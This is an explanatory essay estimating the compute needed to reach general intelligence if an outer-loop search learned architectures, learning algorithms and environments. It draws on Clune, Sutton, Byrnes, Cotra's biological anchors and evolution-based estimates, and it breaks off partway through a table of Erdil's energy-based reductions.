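# How much compute general intelligence would need if environments and algorithms were learned instead of designed by hand

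## Hand-designed and automatically learned routes to general intelligence

AI researchers use "general intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to handle nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans do. Nobody knows for certain how to build a machine with this ability. People can design the machine's learning method and choose what it learns from, as most AI research has done. They can also write a search program that tries many designs and keeps the ones that learn best, much as natural selection did with animal brains. Such a search needs less human ingenuity but far more computation, so whether it is feasible depends on how much computation it would take. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, argued for this approach in 2019 but left open how much computation it would need.

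### Learning one game

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain learning by trial and error with a racing game. At each step, the program that learns to drive, called the *agent*, receives a description of its situation, which includes the pixels of the track and perhaps its speed and the time since the start. It responds with an action (steer, speed up, brake). The game then supplies the next situation and a *reward*, a number that measures success. In a simple version, the reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. To make speed matter, the designers multiply the reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes. With γ = 0.99, the reward for finishing after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and after 200 steps it is only about 0.13. The track, the possible actions and the reward make up the *learning environment*.

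A neural network chooses the agent's actions. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called its *weight*. The *architecture* specifies the number and kinds of layers and how they are connected. The *learning algorithm* is the rule for changing the weights based on experience. In DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known rule for games, the network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. DQN moves these estimates towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). *Training* repeats this adjustment over thousands or millions of steps. The agent starts by driving more or less at random and, if training succeeds, learns to finish the race quickly.

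In the hand-designed route, people choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environment, and the computer finds only the weights. One such training run is an *inner loop*, as is one animal's learning during its life. An *outer loop* is a search that runs many inner loops. It changes something that people would otherwise have fixed, such as the update rule, lets agents learn under the new version, measures how well they did, and uses the result to choose the next change. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Evolution is also an outer loop, because selection changed the genes that lay out brains, and each animal learned during its own life between those changes.

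Both loops use *compute*, the amount of calculation, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two numbers is one such operation. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second. Some older sources write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with the total. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a chip ten times slower needs ten days for the same total. A factor of ten is an *order of magnitude*, so 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, more than 10^24 FLOP.

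### Clune's two routes

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) calls the usual way of doing AI research the "manual AI approach" and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, and most machine learning papers propose or refine one of these. Clune lists more than fifty candidates, including convolution (a network layout suited to images), memory modules, planning algorithms and exploration methods, and calls the list very partial. In the second phase, researchers must combine the blocks into one working machine.

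Clune thought researchers rarely confronted the problem of combining the building blocks of intelligence. A version of a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and there are very many possible combinations. Each block is also probably hard to inspect, so engineers would struggle to tell which one was at fault when the whole system failed. The notable attempts he cited combined about six to thirteen blocks, but general intelligence might take dozens or hundreds. Clune also doubted that a research culture of small teams, each publishing a few papers a year, suited a job he compared to the Apollo program.

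His alternative was an *AI-generating algorithm* (AI-GA), an outer loop that produces general AI by learning as much of the machine as possible. It has three components, which he called pillars.

The outer loop would learn both the architecture and the learning algorithm. Search programs were already learning architectures for image recognition. Some methods for learning the algorithm search for starting weights from which an ordinary training rule can learn a new task quickly. Others train a network with internal memory until it can learn through changes in its activity, without further changes to its weights.

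The remaining pillar is the learning environments, which Clune considered the least understood and probably the hardest. He included it because an outer loop that searches for a good learning algorithm has to test each candidate on a range of tasks, and if people write those tasks, they have only replaced the work of designing algorithms with the work of designing environments. The search also cannot simply reward intelligence. In an illustration Clune borrowed from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get no signal until the organisms were about as clever as a child. He therefore preferred an open-ended search, which keeps generating new challenges together with agents able to solve them, and he expected that general intelligence would eventually emerge as a solution to some of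 those challenges.

Clune's main historical argument for this approach comes from computer vision. Researchers at first tried to program vision by hand. They then designed detectors for edges, textures and object parts (the best known were HOG and SIFT) and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute to learn the whole system, including the features, and the learned systems performed better and applied to more tasks. The precedent is sound, but it only partly supports Clune's case, because people still designed the networks and training rules that displaced HOG and SIFT. To argue that these parts could be learned too, he pointed to architecture searches that had produced the best results of their day on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition.

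Clune saw evolution as proof that a very simple algorithm can produce general intelligence under the right conditions. No other method has done so. But this proof doesn't usefully limit how much compute is needed, since natural evolution used what he called "unfathomable amounts of computation". He was betting that researchers could identify what made evolution work and reproduce those ingredients with far less of it.

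Clune also hypothesised that an AI-GA would need fewer building blocks than the hand-designed route. Its designers might supply some of them, such as the types of artificial neuron or a rule for keeping varied populations of agents, and leave the search to find the rest. This is the most speculative of his reasons, because he gave no count of the blocks for either route.

Clune wrote that the hand-designed route had an advantage because it is more compute-efficient and the compute that AI-GAs need was not yet available. Learned environments alone, he wrote, might take orders of magnitude more compute than anyone had. He expected hand-designed systems to perform better and be more useful to society in the near to middle term. He still thought an AI-GA was more likely to reach general intelligence first, though with high uncertainty. One of his main reasons was that AI-GAs can easily absorb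 the exponentially growing compute he expected. He added that he would have been much more confident if vastly more compute had appeared the next day, so his forecast depends on an amount of compute that he did not estimate.

### The bitter lesson

Clune cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from reward, as in the racing game), to support the claim that growing compute changes which methods win. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps in the short run and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computation. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their compute were fixed, but soon have far more of it.

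Sutton gave four cases. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. The fourth case is computer vision, which Clune also uses. Sutton concluded that people should "build in only the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity.

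Clune reads this as support for the automated route. If general methods that use compute keep displacing human design, he expects them to displace the human design of learning algorithms too. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reads the essay as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program. He says it does not tell people to stop writing learning algorithms, since every positive example in it is a learning algorithm that humans wrote.

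Byrnes describes the essay almost correctly. His description does not fit the 1997 chess program, since Sutton notes that learning played no big role in it, but it would fit all four cases if "learning algorithm" were replaced with "search or learning method". In none of them did an outer loop invent the winning method. Clune extends the pattern by one level, to the learning algorithms themselves, and this extension holds only if they resemble image classifiers in the respects that made learning succeed for image classification.

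Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argues that they do not. He thinks automated design works best for algorithms that need little compute to run, so that the search can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about what trucks and dogs look like. By contrast, a learning algorithm can run for weeks on a large computer, and it works by a few general principles that people can understand and write down.

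*Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes AutoML-Zero, an experiment at Google in which a search started from basic mathematical operations and arrived at gradient descent, the standard method of nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Esteban Real, who led the work, said the result took about six lines of code. So a search can find a learning rule with very little help. The rule was also short enough for people to have found it long before, as Byrnes would expect.

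Byrnes also claimed in 2021 that no well-known learning algorithm had come from an automated search and that, as far as he knew, no such search had led to state-of-the-art results. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project in which an outer loop learned the update rule. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. It is less clear how well the rule works under other conditions. When Gaspard tried it with much smaller networks than DeepMind's, it beat DQN on two of six games and lost on the other four. DiscoRL weakens Byrnes's argument from precedent, but it doesn't affect his argument about the compute needed to test each candidate.

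Sutton does not treat every compute-hungry method as an application of his lesson. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled". By Patel's account, Sutton considers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. The lesson is a generalisation about which kinds of method have worked best, and its author and the builders of the largest current systems can disagree about what falls under it.

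### Between the two routes

Few projects follow only one route. Clune expected hybrids and wrote that it would often be hard to say which path a group was on. A project can use learning for one of the three parts, or for only a piece of one, and leave the rest to people. For example, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie et al., 2025) studies learned algorithms that replace certain components of reinforcement learning while the others stay hand-designed.

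| Project | Architecture | Learning algorithm | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on a video game | people | people | people |
| Architecture search | outer loop | people | people |
| DiscoRL | people | outer loop | people (103 games) |
| GREMLIN | people | outer loop | random generator that a person specified |
| AI-GA, as Clune proposed it | outer loop | outer loop | outer loop |

GREMLIN shows how much design can remain even when a computer generates the environments. Gaspard, an independent researcher, replaced DiscoRL's human-made games with sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. He still set each game to have four actions and last 128 steps, fixed the form of the reward, and kept only games on which an algorithm related to DQN could learn something. The outer loop improved the learning rule, since agents using the trained rule outscored agents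 using the untrained one on all 26 games he tested. However, DQN scored higher on most of them, including all six that humans had designed. Gaspard presents the work, a single run on a small budget, as a proof of concept.

People can also contribute data. In 2019 Clune suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet, and the use of human data became central in his later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. There he says AI-GAs are possible without "a planet-sized computer" if they build on human datasets. One of his examples is an agent that learned to play a video game by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video and only then trained on reward. He says meta-learning could in theory teach an agent to explore from scratch, but it "might take forever". An AI-GA that starts from recorded human behaviour resembles evolution less than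 the one Clune first described, and would presumably need much less compute.

The compute that the automated route requires therefore depends on how much people design by hand. For any given design, the *compute required* is the total FLOP that the outer loop and all its inner loops use before they produce a generally intelligent learner. The *compute available* is the total FLOP a project could obtain, which is the speed of its machines in FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds it can keep them running. Better search methods reduce the compute required, and cheaper or more numerous chips increase the compute available. Clune leaves open whether enough compute will be available for the automated route before hand-designed methods reach general intelligence on their own.

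## Why searching for a learning algorithm costs many times more than running one

An outer loop can find out how good a learning algorithm is only by letting an agent learn with it. It therefore pays for at least one training run for every candidate it tries, and the bill comes to:

total compute = candidates tried × training runs per candidate × (cost of the learner + cost of its environment)

In symbols, C = N × R × (L + E). L is the FLOP that the agent's network uses in one run, both to choose actions and to update its weights. E is the FLOP that the simulated world uses in that run. If the outer loop searches over environments as well as algorithms, N is the number of algorithm-environment pairs it tests, so testing a thousand algorithms in each of a thousand environments makes a million candidates.

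R is usually greater than 1 because training starts from random weights, so a good algorithm can do badly in a single run by chance. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie and colleagues compared search methods by testing the finished algorithms from 16 random starts in each environment. They ran each outer search only once because of the compute it required.

The formula also applies when people design the algorithm by hand. N is then the number of versions they train, including the ones that fail. They can keep N low because they look at a failed run, form a theory of what went wrong, and skip the candidates that the theory rules out. An outer loop that uses only the final score has to try many of those candidates.

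### A million lifetimes

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives a figure for the compute needed to train one very capable learner. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was estimating the requirements for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not quite the same as general intelligence, but she thought such a system would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

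Her central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumes a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. One lifetime of learning then takes 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose an outer loop tests a million candidate learning algorithms for one lifetime each, at 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, in an environment that takes so little compute that E is close to zero. The search takes 10^6 × 10^24 = 10^30 FLOP. Now suppose a small test, a *proxy*, takes 10,000 times less compute than a lifetime. A million proxy runs take 10^6 × 10^20 = 10^26 FLOP, and full lifetimes for the best hundred candidates take another 10^26. This smaller search is useful only if the proxy ranks the candidates correctly. If proxy scores were unrelated to lifetime performance, the hundred finalists would be a random draw, and the best algorithm would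 have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them.

Assuming that a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP is also optimistic, since current methods learn much more slowly than people. Cotra estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and that DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. To allow for this and other inefficiencies, she multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 when estimating the compute needed to train TAI. A million training runs of that size would take 10^33 FLOP.

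Simulating the environment could raise the total further. A chessboard takes almost no compute to simulate, but a detailed physical world with many inhabitants might take more than the agent does. Cotra expected environments to need substantially less compute than agents, and her formula for training compute has no term for environments.

### Making each test cheaper

Most proxies are small versions of the real thing, such as a network with thousands of weights instead of billions, or a simple game instead of a rich world. People who design systems by hand use them too. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope, gives the example of OpenAI, which tuned the training process for GPT-4 on small models before the one large run.

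Small tests can rank algorithms in the wrong order. Goldie and colleagues searched for a replacement for the part of PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm, that limits how far an agent's behaviour may change in one update. The versions that a language model proposed scored clearly worse than the others on the search tasks but better on new tasks. An outer loop that selected versions by their scores on the search tasks would have discarded the ones that transferred best.

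A proxy can also be too small for the ability to appear at all. Cotra guessed that learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with at least 3 × 10^9 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). If she was right, candidates tested in much smaller networks would all fail, and their scores would be little help in telling which was better.

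*Early stopping* saves compute by abandoning weak candidates partway. An outer loop might give each of 1,024 candidates 1/1,024 of a full run, keep the better half, double the run length, and repeat until one candidate has had a full run. Each of the eleven rounds uses as much compute as one full run, even if every run restarts from the beginning, so the search uses the compute of eleven full runs instead of 1,024. The method fails when a good learner starts slowly. For example, a foal walks within hours of birth and a human infant takes about a year, so a search that compared them after a week would discard the human.

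A riskier shortcut is to run every candidate for only part of a lifetime. How short that part can safely be depends on what Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell which of two similar learners is better. She measures it in the agent's own experience, which a computer can speed up. For a network that does ten times as much computation per second as a human brain, her median estimate of the compute required rises from about 10^31 FLOP for a horizon of around half a minute to 3 × 10^34 for around nine hours and 10^38 for around a year. If the ability that matters is learning a profession over several months, a half-minute test probably won't detect it.

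Cotra suggests some ways to avoid the wait. A person can approve or reject an action immediately by judging where it will lead, just as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth years before the benefit arrives. The agent can also imitate experts whose behaviour already reflects long-term consequences. Both methods replace computation with human knowledge, so they are easier to use on the hand-designed route or a hybrid than in a search that starts from nothing.

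*Shared weights* reduce the compute needed to search for an architecture. The designers build one large network that contains every candidate architecture, train it once, and score each candidate by running only its part. Testing a thousand architectures then requires one large training run plus a thousand quick tests. However, the shared weights are a compromise among all the candidates, so an architecture that looks mediocre with them might have been the best if trained alone. The method doesn't extend to learning algorithms in any simple way, because one learning algorithm produced the shared weights and the others still need their own training runs.

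### Getting by with fewer tests

The number of runs also depends on how much the outer loop learns from each one. Suppose the candidate is an update rule with many adjustable parameters, which together make up a list θ. In *evolution strategies*, a common form of evolutionary search, the program adds random changes to θ to make n variants, runs an inner loop with each, and moves θ towards the variants that scored well:

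change in θ ∝ (1/nσ) × Σ F(θ + σε_i) × ε_i

Here ε_i is the i-th random change, σ sets its size, and F is the score at the end of the inner loop. Each step of the outer loop requires n runs of the inner loop, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands.

Calculus can reduce the compute needed for this search. A training run is a long chain of arithmetic operations. If each is smooth enough, a program can record the chain and work backwards through it to find how each parameter in θ affected the final score. One inner run, plus a backward pass that takes a few times as much compute as that run, gives a direction of improvement for every parameter at once.

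The effects of a small change multiply along the chain. If each step magnifies the change by 1%, 10,000 steps magnify it by a factor of about 10^43, and if each step shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing is left. Researchers therefore usually cut the chain into short pieces, which biases the outer loop towards rules that work well early on. LPG, a learned rule that Goldie and colleagues studied, gets its gradients from pieces of only 20 steps. Evolution strategies need only the final score, so researchers could train another rule, OPEN, on complete runs that can last tens of thousands of steps. OPEN has only about 1,000 parameters, against about 200,000 for LPG. Goldie and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which evolution often found better algorithms than gradients did. Gradients take less compute per step, but that helps little if they lead to a worse rule.

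A *warm start* reduces N by beginning the search at an algorithm that already works, but N can still be large. The search that produced Lion, a rule for updating weights, began from hand-written rules and evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run.

The greater risk is that the search stays close to its starting point. Goldie and colleagues had a language model propose weight-update rules, starting from the standard rule Adam. The search needed only tens of candidates, but the best one came early and closely resembled Adam. Later attempts to use more of the available information did much worse. For LPG, they could find no suitable algorithm to start from, so they left out the language-model search. A warm start therefore borrows from earlier human design, and it is least available where the outer loop would have to find something new.

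### The genome anchor

Cotra's report estimates how much compute a search for a learner might take if it were much more efficient than evolution. She calls this estimate the *genome anchor*. It starts from the idea that evolution searched over small genomes, each of which directed the growth of a large brain, rather than searching directly over all possible large brains. If researchers could do the same, the outer loop would have to set only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

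The calculation multiplies three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

For the first, Cotra uses 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expects artificial designs to be somewhat less efficient. Each data point is one trial of a learner, lasting 1 to 32 years of experience and averaging about 5. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, which she sets at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. She assumes that the amount of data needed grows slightly more slowly than the parameter count, as it does for existing neural networks.

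Her median result is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Five years is about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, so a typical data point takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the human-lifetime figure. The result therefore equals roughly two billion lifetimes of compute, or two to three for each parameter. These two billion trials replace N × R in the formula.

The small genome accounts for much of the saving. Cotra's estimate for an ordinary neural network with similarly long trials is about 10^38 FLOP, because it would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters to set. The report's other 2020 estimates also assume that year's algorithms, and she expected later algorithms to need less compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a finding that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. That error affects her forecast of when TAI would arrive more directly than it affects the genome calculation.

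In its 2022 summary of the report, the research group Epoch AI explains that the genome anchor, unlike an estimate based on all the computation evolution did, assumes that gradients let researchers search far more efficiently than natural selection could. The trials have to be long, according to the summary, because an animal's survival and reproduction give only sparse feedback about its genome.

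Cotra gave the genome anchor a probability of 10%. A network fitting this anchor would do millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between 1 and 100 for ordinary networks. To design one, researchers would have to work out how the genome specifies a brain, or invent something equally compact. Nobody knew whether gradient descent could then search the space of such networks.

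She also checked the idea against a smaller problem. A mouse has about as much DNA as a human. If the genome's size determined the compute required, then training a network with about a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power to learn new video games within an hour of play should have taken 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That much compute cost two to three million dollars at her 2020 prices, but nobody had trained such a network despite various attempts. She found another reading of the anchor more plausible, in which researchers train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks and the genome indicates how many long trials they must add.

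### Slow runs and few bits

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubts that a search like this will produce general AI. He argues against a specific forecast, in which an outer algorithm does most of the design work and the resulting inner algorithm is generally intelligent when it runs alone, but people looking at it cannot tell how it learns. He does expect outer loops that tune the settings of human-written algorithms to play a part.

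Byrnes's main concern is time. A learner that starts from scratch has to build a common-sense understanding of the world before anyone can judge it. That takes a child years, and Byrnes thinks early artificial versions would need at least weeks or months per run. Developers would inspect each run and work out what to change rather than wait decades for an outer loop to improve the learner one edit at a time. The outer loop would get perhaps dozens of *bits* of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is enough to tune a few settings but not to specify a new kind of learning algorithm. AlphaStar's training, by contrast, drew on many gigabytes.

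Running candidates in parallel weakens this argument but doesn't remove it. Picking the best of a million candidates supplies about 20 bits of information, because 2^20 is about a million. Ten years of monthly rounds would use 120 million lifetimes, or 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, and supply about 2,400 bits. That is far more than dozens of bits, but it is only 300 bytes, compared with the genome's 750 million. An outer loop that uses every candidate's score, as evolution strategies do, can extract more information from the same runs.

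A commenter under the essay objected that searches had already produced learning algorithms, and cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that arrived at temporal-difference learning, the principle behind DQN's moving target. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen one formula, of at most 104 bits, and that humans had written the code around it, probably thousands of lines. The researchers had also deliberately made their search space broad enough to include existing algorithms. Byrnes convincingly shows that people did most of the design. But the example also shows that a short formula can matter a great deal, and a search that Byrnes would consider slow could easily find one of 104 bits.

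The long runs may be avoidable, because an outer loop need not make every new version start from nothing. Evolution mostly could not avoid starting over because, as Pope describes it, what each generation of animals learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Software can copy the knowledge of one version into the next. If testing a new version then took one day of experience instead of 32 years, each test would use about 10,000 times less compute, the same reduction as the proxy gives in the worked example.

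Byrnes had considered carrying knowledge over while changing the algorithm around it, and thought this would bring human design back in. People would have to build a separate store for the knowledge, which would fix much of how the system works. Another commenter asked why the search could not be given the ability to copy pieces of a learned brain and left to discover how to use that ability. Byrnes answered that learned content and learning machinery might be inseparable, so that an edit meant for one would damage the other. He conceded that this did not disprove the idea, but still thought it unlikely to work.

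A further risk, which neither of them raised, is that the knowledge an old algorithm built may work best with similar algorithms. If so, the search would favour small changes and miss a better learner that had to start from scratch.

### Solving the problem twice

Byrnes's other main argument is about a system that starts with extensive knowledge and can also extend it on its own. During training, the outer algorithm has to build up an understanding of the world, for instance by reconciling the idea that demand falls as prices rise with studies in which minimum wages did not reduce employment. After training, the inner algorithm has to do the same kind of work by itself, using a different mechanism that nobody designed. Developers would therefore have to solve the central problem of general AI twice. Byrnes thinks they would more likely solve it once, by leaving the outer algorithm running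 while the system is in use.

He adds that the two goals compete. An agent that must read a biology textbook and then pass a quiz can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it already knows, the less training rewards improvements in its ability to learn. He admits that this is the weakest part of his case.

Several replies pointed to GPT-3, which, once trained, can read a few examples of a new task and carry it out with its weights fixed. On this view, ordinary gradient descent had already found a learning procedure inside a network, in one training run instead of a million. Pope makes the related point that the best known way to turn compute into ability is to train one large model, and that splitting the same compute among millions of tiny, slightly different models does worse.

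If in-context learning can grow into human-like learning, much of the multiplication in the cost formula disappears. Byrnes doubted that it could, because working through a text changes only the network's temporary activity, and he thought that learning a long series of new ideas that build on one another, such as linear algebra, would require changes to the weights. A commenter answered that the system could write to an external memory instead, and doubted that constant weight changes would be more efficient by many orders of magnitude. Cotra noted in 2020 that nearly everything GPT-3 learned to do in context would take a person less than a minute, so its success did not show that short training examples are enough for slower kinds of learning.

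Cotra and Byrnes also disagreed about whether people would design the learning algorithm themselves. Cotra thought people were relatively unlikely to write a rule that learns as efficiently as humans do, since gradient descent had not improved dramatically in decades of use. She therefore expected an outer loop to find one. Byrnes expected people to keep inventing better learning algorithms, as they had with the transformer, the architecture of GPT-3.

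Byrnes also warned that a learner found by search might take a lot of compute to run. A network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a learner that needs to sort a list or look something up in memory must use them to imitate these operations, perhaps with many times the compute. In the formula, this would raise L for every run. Byrnes had not measured this penalty, and neither had a commenter who thought it would be well under a factor of ten, because designers can choose a network that suits their chips and let the search learn to use the network's efficient operations.

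The same commenter took the weak progress of meta-learning as a modest reason to expect longer timelines. He suggested that a fully learned approach might take something like 10^33 operations with foreseeable algorithms, where he might otherwise have said 10^28.

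## Estimates from the computation done by evolution

The genome anchor assumes a search that is more efficient than natural selection. To see how much compute a search might need without that advantage, several researchers have tried to add up the computation that natural selection used. Evolution produced human intelligence from animals with hardly any nervous system, so that amount of compute was enough at least once.

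Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument gives no figure for compute. The second is about genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidates as evolution does. If a computer can apply as much selection as our ancestors went through, such a program should produce comparable results, including systems that match people in virtually all domains. This second argument holds only if evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke, and the method becomes practical only when computers are fast enough.

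In the formula C = N × R × (L + E), each animal that ever lived counts as one training run. Estimates that count neurons add up L, the computation done by all those nervous systems. They leave out E, the computation needed to simulate the environment, because evolution took place in the physical world.

### Ten septillion neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip much of the rest. For example, engineers don't need to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy, since computers run on electricity. Counting only nervous systems leaves out bacteria and other simple cells, of which about 5 × 10^30 are alive today.

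The estimate is based on the number of neurons rather than the number of animals because most of the compute would probably go into simulating brains. There are about 10^19 insects in the world, and a fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, so there are about 10^24 insect neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to include birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals gives a total of 10^25. Humans add very little to this, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

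The compute needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies this by 1,000 to 10,000, for a maximum of about 10^10. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units might need 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the simplest of these, or 1 to 10 FLOP per neuron per second.

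Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of evolution in one year:

speed required = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × speed-up

The paper's upper figure is 10^44 FLOP/s, which comes from the most detailed model (10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9). Its lower figure is 10^31, but its inputs give 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34. The paper does not show the working. The very simple neuron model gives 10^37, so Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted the same three orders of magnitude twice.

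Shulman and Bostrom then compared their estimate with available hardware. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the printed lower figure. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap, which is clearly true of the recomputed figure but only barely true of the printed one.

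Multiplying these speeds by the length of the run, one year or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, gives totals that can be compared with the other estimates. The printed range becomes 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the recomputed lower end becomes 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The total doesn't depend on the run lasting one year, because a slower computer would do the same operations over a longer time.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

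Cotra made a similar calculation in 2020 for the *evolution anchor*. Under this hypothesis, using human-designed architectures and training methods takes almost as much compute as simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected neurons.

Her calculation has three inputs. The earliest nervous systems probably appeared when animals split from other complex life about 6 × 10^8 years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. For the population she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms with between 10^20 and 10^22 individuals alive today, and took 10^21. She assumed that each worm's nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s, noting that the well-studied species *C. elegans* has around 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. The result is:

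10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Using a worm as the average ancestor of humans seems reasonable because the numbers of tiny animals have probably stayed much the same, while there were far fewer people for most of history. By Cotra's figures, the seven billion people alive in 2020 did about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 10^25 FLOP/s of all nematodes. Insects, which she left out, would not change the result much. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her figure implies about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons would add 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s and raise the total to about 4 × 10^41 FLOP.

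Even the original estimate of 10^41 FLOP equals 10^17 human lifetimes of learning at 10^24 FLOP each, and is about thirty million times the genome anchor.

Cotra gave a 10% probability that the evolution anchor best describes the minimum compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She gave 80% to hypotheses requiring less compute and the remaining 10% to the possibility that even more is needed. She thought someone could defend 25% for that possibility, but not 50%. In forecasting dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than the evolution anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten, her headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. This is little evidence about the evolution anchor, which she expected to be the relevant figure only if all the hypotheses requiring less compute were wrong.

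Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the anchor a "soft upper bound" on what people should need. Cotra's distribution for this hypothesis fits that description, but the bound is very soft, since the median is about 10^41 and roughly half the distribution lies above it. She believed that engineers could easily improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, so she could have moved the distribution down. She left it alone, which she described as "an easy fudge", partly because she might have undercounted. She had not included the precursors of neurons, and simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects to treating the figure as an actual upper bound because it leaves out the compute needed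 to simulate the environment.

### From sunlight to operations

The forecaster Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy instead of a count of animals. Computation takes energy, so the energy that reaches Earth limits how much computation can have happened here. His calculation, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe, starts from 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight that Earth absorbs and later radiates back into space as heat.

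To convert joules into operations, Erdil used the *Landauer limit*, the least energy that a physical system can use to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is the Boltzmann constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 has only one possible state after erasure. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by absorbing heat. The limit does not apply to *reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information.

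Erdil first set T at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space. One erasure then takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, and Earth's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduced this figure in four steps:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
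| Most of Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
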